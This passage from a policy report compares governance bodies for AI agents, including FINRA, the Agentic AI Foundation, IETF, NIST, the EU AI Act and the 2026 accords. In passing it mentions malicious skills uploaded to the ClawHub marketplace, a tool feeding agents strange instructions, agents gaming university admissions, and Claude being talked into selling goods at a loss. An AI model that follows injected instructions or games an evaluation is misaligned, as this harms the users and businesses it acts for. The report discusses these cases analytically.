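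Dochtor Kennedy, who represents brokers in other challenges, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA's own process produced. Other courts may narrow FINRA's powers. In 2026 a different appeals court held that FINRA could discipline a firm's owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

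### When supervised self-regulation works

FINRA's penalties matter because a firm can't trade for the public unless it is a member. A company that signs a voluntary AI safety code can usually withdraw and keep selling. Booking agents would face a similar requirement if the law made their deployers join a self-regulatory body, or if card networks let only registered agents pay. Existing members might use these rules to keep out competitors, so a rejected company should be able to appeal to someone outside the industry.

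A public regulator that can overrule the industry body provides that appeal, but its review takes time. FINRA found in 2023 that Alpine was still overcharging customers, and the two were still in court three years later. An agent that can misspend 72,000 euros a day needs a faster procedure, in which the industry body freezes the agent's permissions at once and the regulator decides within days whether to expel the deployer. The regulator also needs enough staff and evidence of its own to disagree with the body it supervises, or Kennedy's criticism would apply to it too.

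A regulator like the SEC is harder to find for agents, because the SEC has authority over one country's markets, while a single booking by an agent may involve three countries. Card networks handle this by using the same contracts across borders and leaving each country to set its own consumer protections. An agent network could do the same, but a deployer might then base itself in the country with the weakest supervision.

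Public records could be more useful for agents than for brokers. Few investors look up a broker before every trade, but a hotel's software could check a deployer's record before every booking. These automated checks could also spread a false complaint to thousands of hotels within minutes, so deployers would need a quick way to correct errors without being able to erase genuine complaints.

Marek can't file a chargeback because he never paid for anything, but securities regulation offers a precedent for his problem. Some traders place orders they intend to cancel in order to mislead others about demand, which is called spoofing. Spoofing harms people who never dealt with the trader, and FINRA looks for it by combining order records from many firms and exchanges. The search company held extra rooms to give its customers a choice, which is less dishonest than spoofing, but a body with the booking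 records of many hotels could find these extra holds in the same way.

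## Who makes the rules for agents today

Nobody has authority over every search company, so nobody can limit hotel holds everywhere. Companies that build and sell agent technology write most of the technical rules for agents. Governments have also written rules, but mainly for companies that develop AI models.

### What a seat costs

In December 2025 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit through which companies develop shared software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. The foundation now hosts ten projects, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026), and has 305 member organisations, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

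A member's power depends largely on what it pays, as the price list on the Agentic AI Foundation's website shows.

| Level | Dues for a company already in the Linux Foundation | Formal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; all eight places are taken | A guaranteed seat on the board |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Nominating people for committees |
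| Associate | Free, for approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that each also has a seat on the committee that reviews new projects. Nalley lists seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and commerce. Any member can join one, and any paying member can chair one, though the first chairs all came from the Platinum and Gold levels. In January 2026 a Shopify executive joined the board to represent the Gold members.

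Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and NIST, the American standards agency, both joined the Agentic AI Foundation as associates, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Associates have fewer formal rights than a small software company that pays $5,000. A non-profit can buy more influence, as the Gates Foundation did by joining at the Gold level, but few consumer groups can afford the $200,000 fee.

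The board controls the budget and chooses which projects to host, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. MCP's maintainers include employees of Anthropic and AWS, so the same companies have influence at both levels.

The foundation can't make anyone use MCP or punish a company whose agents behave badly, but it can quickly change what agents do when its largest members agree. On 26 January 2026 it released an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a chat. Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the extension together, and within a month ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported it. A rule that every booking request must name the company responsible could spread just as fast if the same companies wanted it.

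People who use agents have no seat on the board, and neither do people like Marek who are affected by them. Another Linux Foundation body, for cloud software, does give users a role through an advisory board that CNCF (2026) describes as "the voice of the end users". Those users are companies that run the software, so a similar board for agents would still not include someone like Ana.

### A naming system and the companies that sell names

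Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's identity to a domain name, became a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026. According to the Linux Foundation, a technical steering committee now governs it and eleven organisations support it. The announcement describes the specification as formalised, but *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) reports that the project's website still calls all seven documents drafts. That article comes from Le Fil IA, a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents.

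Le Fil IA also reports that the code first appeared under the account of GoDaddy, which sells domain names. Every agent in the system needs a domain, so wide adoption could bring GoDaddy new customers. The trade site CircleID makes this point in *Every Agent Needs a Name*.

GoDaddy's defence is that websites solved this problem decades ago. Its strategy chief, Jared Sine, argues in the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* that agents need an identity tied to a real organisation. He may well be right, and reusing domain names is cheaper than inventing a new system. But a company that sells domain names has reason to keep registration easy. Ana would be safer if the registrar also checked who owned the domain. The draft design makes an official company identifier optional.

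### Bodies with wider access

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no paying members. Anyone can join its mailing lists for free, and people take part as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached "rough consensus", without a formal vote. The Internet Society, sponsors and meeting fees cover the costs. Companies can ignore IETF standards, but their products may then not work with everyone else's.

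Flanagan attended the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, where several sessions dealt with agents. Two working groups, one on delegated access and one on the identity of running software, discussed whether an identifier should stand for a program or for a single running copy of it. This matters when an agent creates a second agent for part of a job, because the service they use may not be able to identify which of the two it is interacting with. Another session, called AUDIT, covered delegation and how to trace what agents do. Participants hold exploratory sessions like this one before deciding whether to start a working group, so a standard may be years away.

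Ana could join these discussions, but she would need to follow long technical arguments in her spare time, while most regular participants are paid by their employers to take part. Open access therefore helps privacy specialists and campaigners more than it helps ordinary users, though specialists can raise users' concerns, as Flanagan does.

Microsoft and a group of identity companies founded the Decentralized Identity Foundation in 2017. Its members elect a steering committee, and its working group on trusted AI agents maintains the delegation framework KYA-OS. The foundation can publish specifications but can't make anyone adopt them, and there are many competing projects. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compares projects by their downloads and programming activity. Companies have largely settled on two protocols for messages between agents and access to tools,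 but no approach to identity and delegation has clearly won. The most downloaded identity project is Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, which lets a website identify the agent contacting it but not whom the agent acts for. Edwards, a member of the foundation's working group, runs two identity companies, so he has an interest in the outcome.

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative encourages industry to write standards, supports open protocols, and funds research on agents' security and identity. American taxpayers pay for it, and anyone can comment on NIST's drafts, but its officials decide what to publish. NIST is not a regulator, so its guidance is compulsory only if a law, another agency or a customer's contract requires it, as US government contracts often do.

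| Body | Who decides | Who pays | What it can enforce | Place for users and affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | A board with eight guaranteed Platinum seats | Member companies | Which projects it hosts | Consumer groups can join without a vote |
| Decentralized Identity Foundation | A steering committee that members elect | Mainly members | The content of its own specifications | No reserved seat |
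| IETF | Participants, by rough consensus | The Internet Society, sponsors and attendees | The content of its own standards | No reserved seat, but anyone can take part |
| NIST's initiative | NIST officials | American taxpayers | Nothing directly | Public comment |

### Do vendors have too much control?

The day after the Agentic AI Foundation opened, a subscriber to a web-standards mailing list called its Platinum price "a pay for access model" in the thread *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Juan Caballero, who works for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, attended the foundation's Amsterdam conference in September 2026. His *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (2026) describes a main stage of mostly sponsored talks and "a healthy portion" of sales pitches, though he also found much of the technical content useful.

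Even some paying members of the Agentic AI Foundation have struggled to be heard. In *A Stronger Voice*, published on the foundation's website, Pineda (2026) admits that many arrived with practical knowledge but found the route to contributing "foggy". He attributes this to the foundation being new.

The usual reply is that vendors must be in charge because they have to build whatever the standard requires. Edwards' figures give this some support, since he finds that heavily announced specifications are often not the widely used ones. A standard can therefore have many endorsements and still protect nobody. Vendors also know which rules would be slow, expensive or easy to evade.

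This is a good reason to give vendors votes, but not to give them nearly all the votes. Hotels also have to implement these standards, and users have to accept the results. A protocol's date format matters little to Ana, but she has a large stake in whether a booking request reveals the most she would pay. Marek would benefit if every hold carried an identifier that let hotels count holds. The foundation could reserve two board seats for consumer organisations and pay their expenses. Their representatives could not outvote eight Platinum members, but they would see proposals early and could object in public.

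### A test with 64 items

OpenClaw agents meet in a setting that none of these bodies governs. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) tried to measure how much of a governing system they have. He started from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divided each of these tasks among four institutions, such as a treasury, a legislature and courts, and asked four questions about each of the sixteen institutions, for a total of 64 items.

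| Question | Institutions that pass, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it have the infrastructure it needs? | 9 |
| Does it actively do its job? | 3 |
| Does it coordinate with the other institutions? | 0 |
| Do written principles guide it? | 0 |

An institution earned a point if it had a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, a documented case of its use, and a purpose specific to governance. OpenClaw's system for reporting and fixing security flaws met all three conditions. Reddit and Discord discussions about the project did not, because those sites are general-purpose. Two researchers scored the items separately, using public evidence up to March 2026. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

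OpenClaw scored 12 out of 64, or 19%. Ruan calls this "at most" 19%, but his generous reading of borderline cases gives 19 points (30%), and his strict reading gives 11 (17%). Elsewhere he calls the score a lower bound, since some institutions may work without leaving public evidence. The scoring is also uneven. For example, Moltbook earns a point as infrastructure for moral regulation, although it is a general discussion site like Reddit.

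Attackers put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, where anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish. OpenClaw responded by having a security service scan skills and by hiding suspicious ones. Ruan, who compares the result to a city with police but no courts, says the attackers lost no money and suffered no damage to their identities. A developer whose honest skill was hidden by mistake would have had no formal way to appeal.

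Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes a system for agents built around its own digital token. NetX's *The Social Layer* calls this system the first to implement all four of Parsons' functions and matches each of the sixteen institutions to a NetX product. A low score for OpenClaw therefore helps advertise NetX. The findings may still be correct, and anyone can check whether ClawHub has an appeals process. But researchers without a competing product should repeat the scoring.

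A deeper objection is that the list assumes what a society needs. Ruan accepts that it is a way of organising questions, and that other theories would produce other lists. The list also treats OpenClaw's agents as a society that must supply its own institutions. Ana can already go to a national court, complain to a consumer agency or change banks, so she may not need agents to have their own versions of these. The items also don't all matter equally. An appeals process for hidden skills seems more urgent than an institution for what Ruan calls "kinship and socialization".

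The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how badly governed OpenClaw is. The individual gaps are more useful, especially the lack of coordination, because when one service bans an agent, the others get no warning. Ruan also plausibly suggests that developers have built wallets and marketplaces before courts because these can earn money, while an appeals process is mostly an expense.

### The EU AI Act and the combined behaviour of agents

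The European Union's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024 and also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. Lawmakers drafted it before AI agents were common. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the Act fits agents.

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in certain products and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the justice system. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, with further duties for developers whose models could cause widespread harm. A voluntary code of practice explains how those developers can comply.

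The agent that books Ana's room would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that a university used to choose students probably would be. Suppose applicants' personal agents learned which phrases improved an applicant's chances, and copied them from one another. The university's side would have to manage risks and keep records, but the applicants' agents would probably have no comparable duties, even though both sides contributed to the unfair result.

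The Act divides responsibility among the developer of a model, the company that builds a system on it, and the deployer. This division works best when each can foresee what the system will do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make that harder, because each company lacks information that the others hold. They call this the "many hands" problem. None of the three roles covers how agents from many unrelated companies behave together, so nobody would have a duty to add the search company's holds to its rivals'.

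The Act's tests of quality also fit agents poorly. Accuracy, for example, is a weak measure of whether an agent can resist a persuasive counterparty. Gardhouse and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, a later version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

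Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which supervise most AI systems, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. If a fault in an American model causes an agent in Spain to harm a hotel in Portugal, several authorities may have to decide which of them acts first. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical staff for this work. They also worry that companies help to write the standards that will define compliance, the same complaint that critics make about the technical bodies.

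### Advice from Singapore and reports to the OECD

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises organisations to do four things: choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's access to tools and data; name the people responsible and decide which actions need human approval; test agents before release and monitor them afterwards; and give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

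The framework is voluntary, though organisations remain liable under Singapore's ordinary law for what their agents do. It applies to deployers, so it is more relevant to the search company than rules for model developers are. If the company had followed it, a named manager would have had to answer for the instruction to hold four rooms, but the company could still have decided that the practice was good for customers. Ruan counts the framework among those that suit one organisation's agents but are insufficient for agents that meet across the Internet. His argument here does not depend on Parsons, because an organisation can apply limits and approvals only to agents it controls.

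Reports that organisations send to the OECD give some evidence of what they do. The reports follow a voluntary code for advanced AI that the G7 launched under Japan's presidency. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) summarises the first 31 reports to include questions about agents. Of these organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 describe specific ways to identify risks from agents, and sixteen say how they manage those risks throughout an agent's life.

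Only eight of the 26 assess the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory, data and connections to other systems. One reporting organisation with very few employees asks what each tool "could do without human action", so this kind of assessment doesn't require a large staff.

These figures probably make the industry look better than it is. The organisations volunteered, described their own practices, and are likely to be more careful than those that did not take part. Even an organisation that examines its agent's connections sees only its own side of them. The eight would be more likely to notice that a hotel-comparison tool had started giving their agents strange instructions, but no more likely to notice that forty other companies had the same problem.

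### Three political agreements in 2026

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

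So the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. The history of web certificates is a reason for caution about audits, since DigiNotar passed one every year before it collapsed. Audits could still cover some conduct between agents. For example, an auditor could check how Meta's agent Muse behaves on other companies' websites, if the standards include this. The search company and everyone who runs OpenClaw at home would remain outside the Accord.

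Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help a network if they covered compromised tools as well as dangerous models, but they wouldn't protect people who use Google's agents if Google didn't receive them.

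In September the leaders of Finland and Norway went further by organising a call for compulsory controls on the most advanced AI. But the call is a political statement, so nothing becomes compulsory until the countries that signed it pass laws or conclude a treaty.

| | Who signed | What binds them | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | AI companies and the US president | A voluntary promise, now with dates for six companies | Mainly developers, and their own agents if auditors look at them |
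| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | A voluntary promise without dates | Mainly developers |
| Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call | More than 30 countries | Nothing until governments act on it | Developers of the most advanced models |

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country and, like the Internet Governance Forum, is a place for discussion. It met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the forum's wide membership gives it legitimacy but also creates its main difficulty, because so many governments struggle to agree on anything specific.

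### What the companies propose

Large AI companies have also published their own plans. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them. The companies disagree most about whether a government should be able to stop a model's release.

Anthropic wants a new agency that could test the most advanced models and block any that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would assign outside assessors at random so that companies could not pick lenient ones. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a regulator should license advanced models and the data centres that train them. OpenAI wants the government to build up an existing centre at NIST as its main testing body, but does not say whether that centre could halt a release. Meta rejects review before release because it thinks even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.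 It would instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff.

Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, much like FINRA. Developers would self-certify to this body before releasing significantly more capable models. Audit firms would review each company once a year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own procedures. FINRA is stricter, because it holds every firm to common rules and can expel one that breaks them.

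Each company may sincerely believe in its plan, but it would also benefit from it. A company that already has a large safety staff can handle strict tests more easily, and Meta would avoid delays under a system without review. That is a reason to compare the plans with what users, smaller competitors and foreign governments want before any plan becomes law.

The plans mostly concern powerful models and barely cover networks of agents. Microsoft's comes closest. It would require "safety brakes" that let operators of critical infrastructure disconnect a misbehaving AI system, and it would require cloud companies to know who their customers are. If the search company rented its computers from such a provider, a regulator could find out who ran the agent, but the provider would not have to ask how many rooms the agent was holding.
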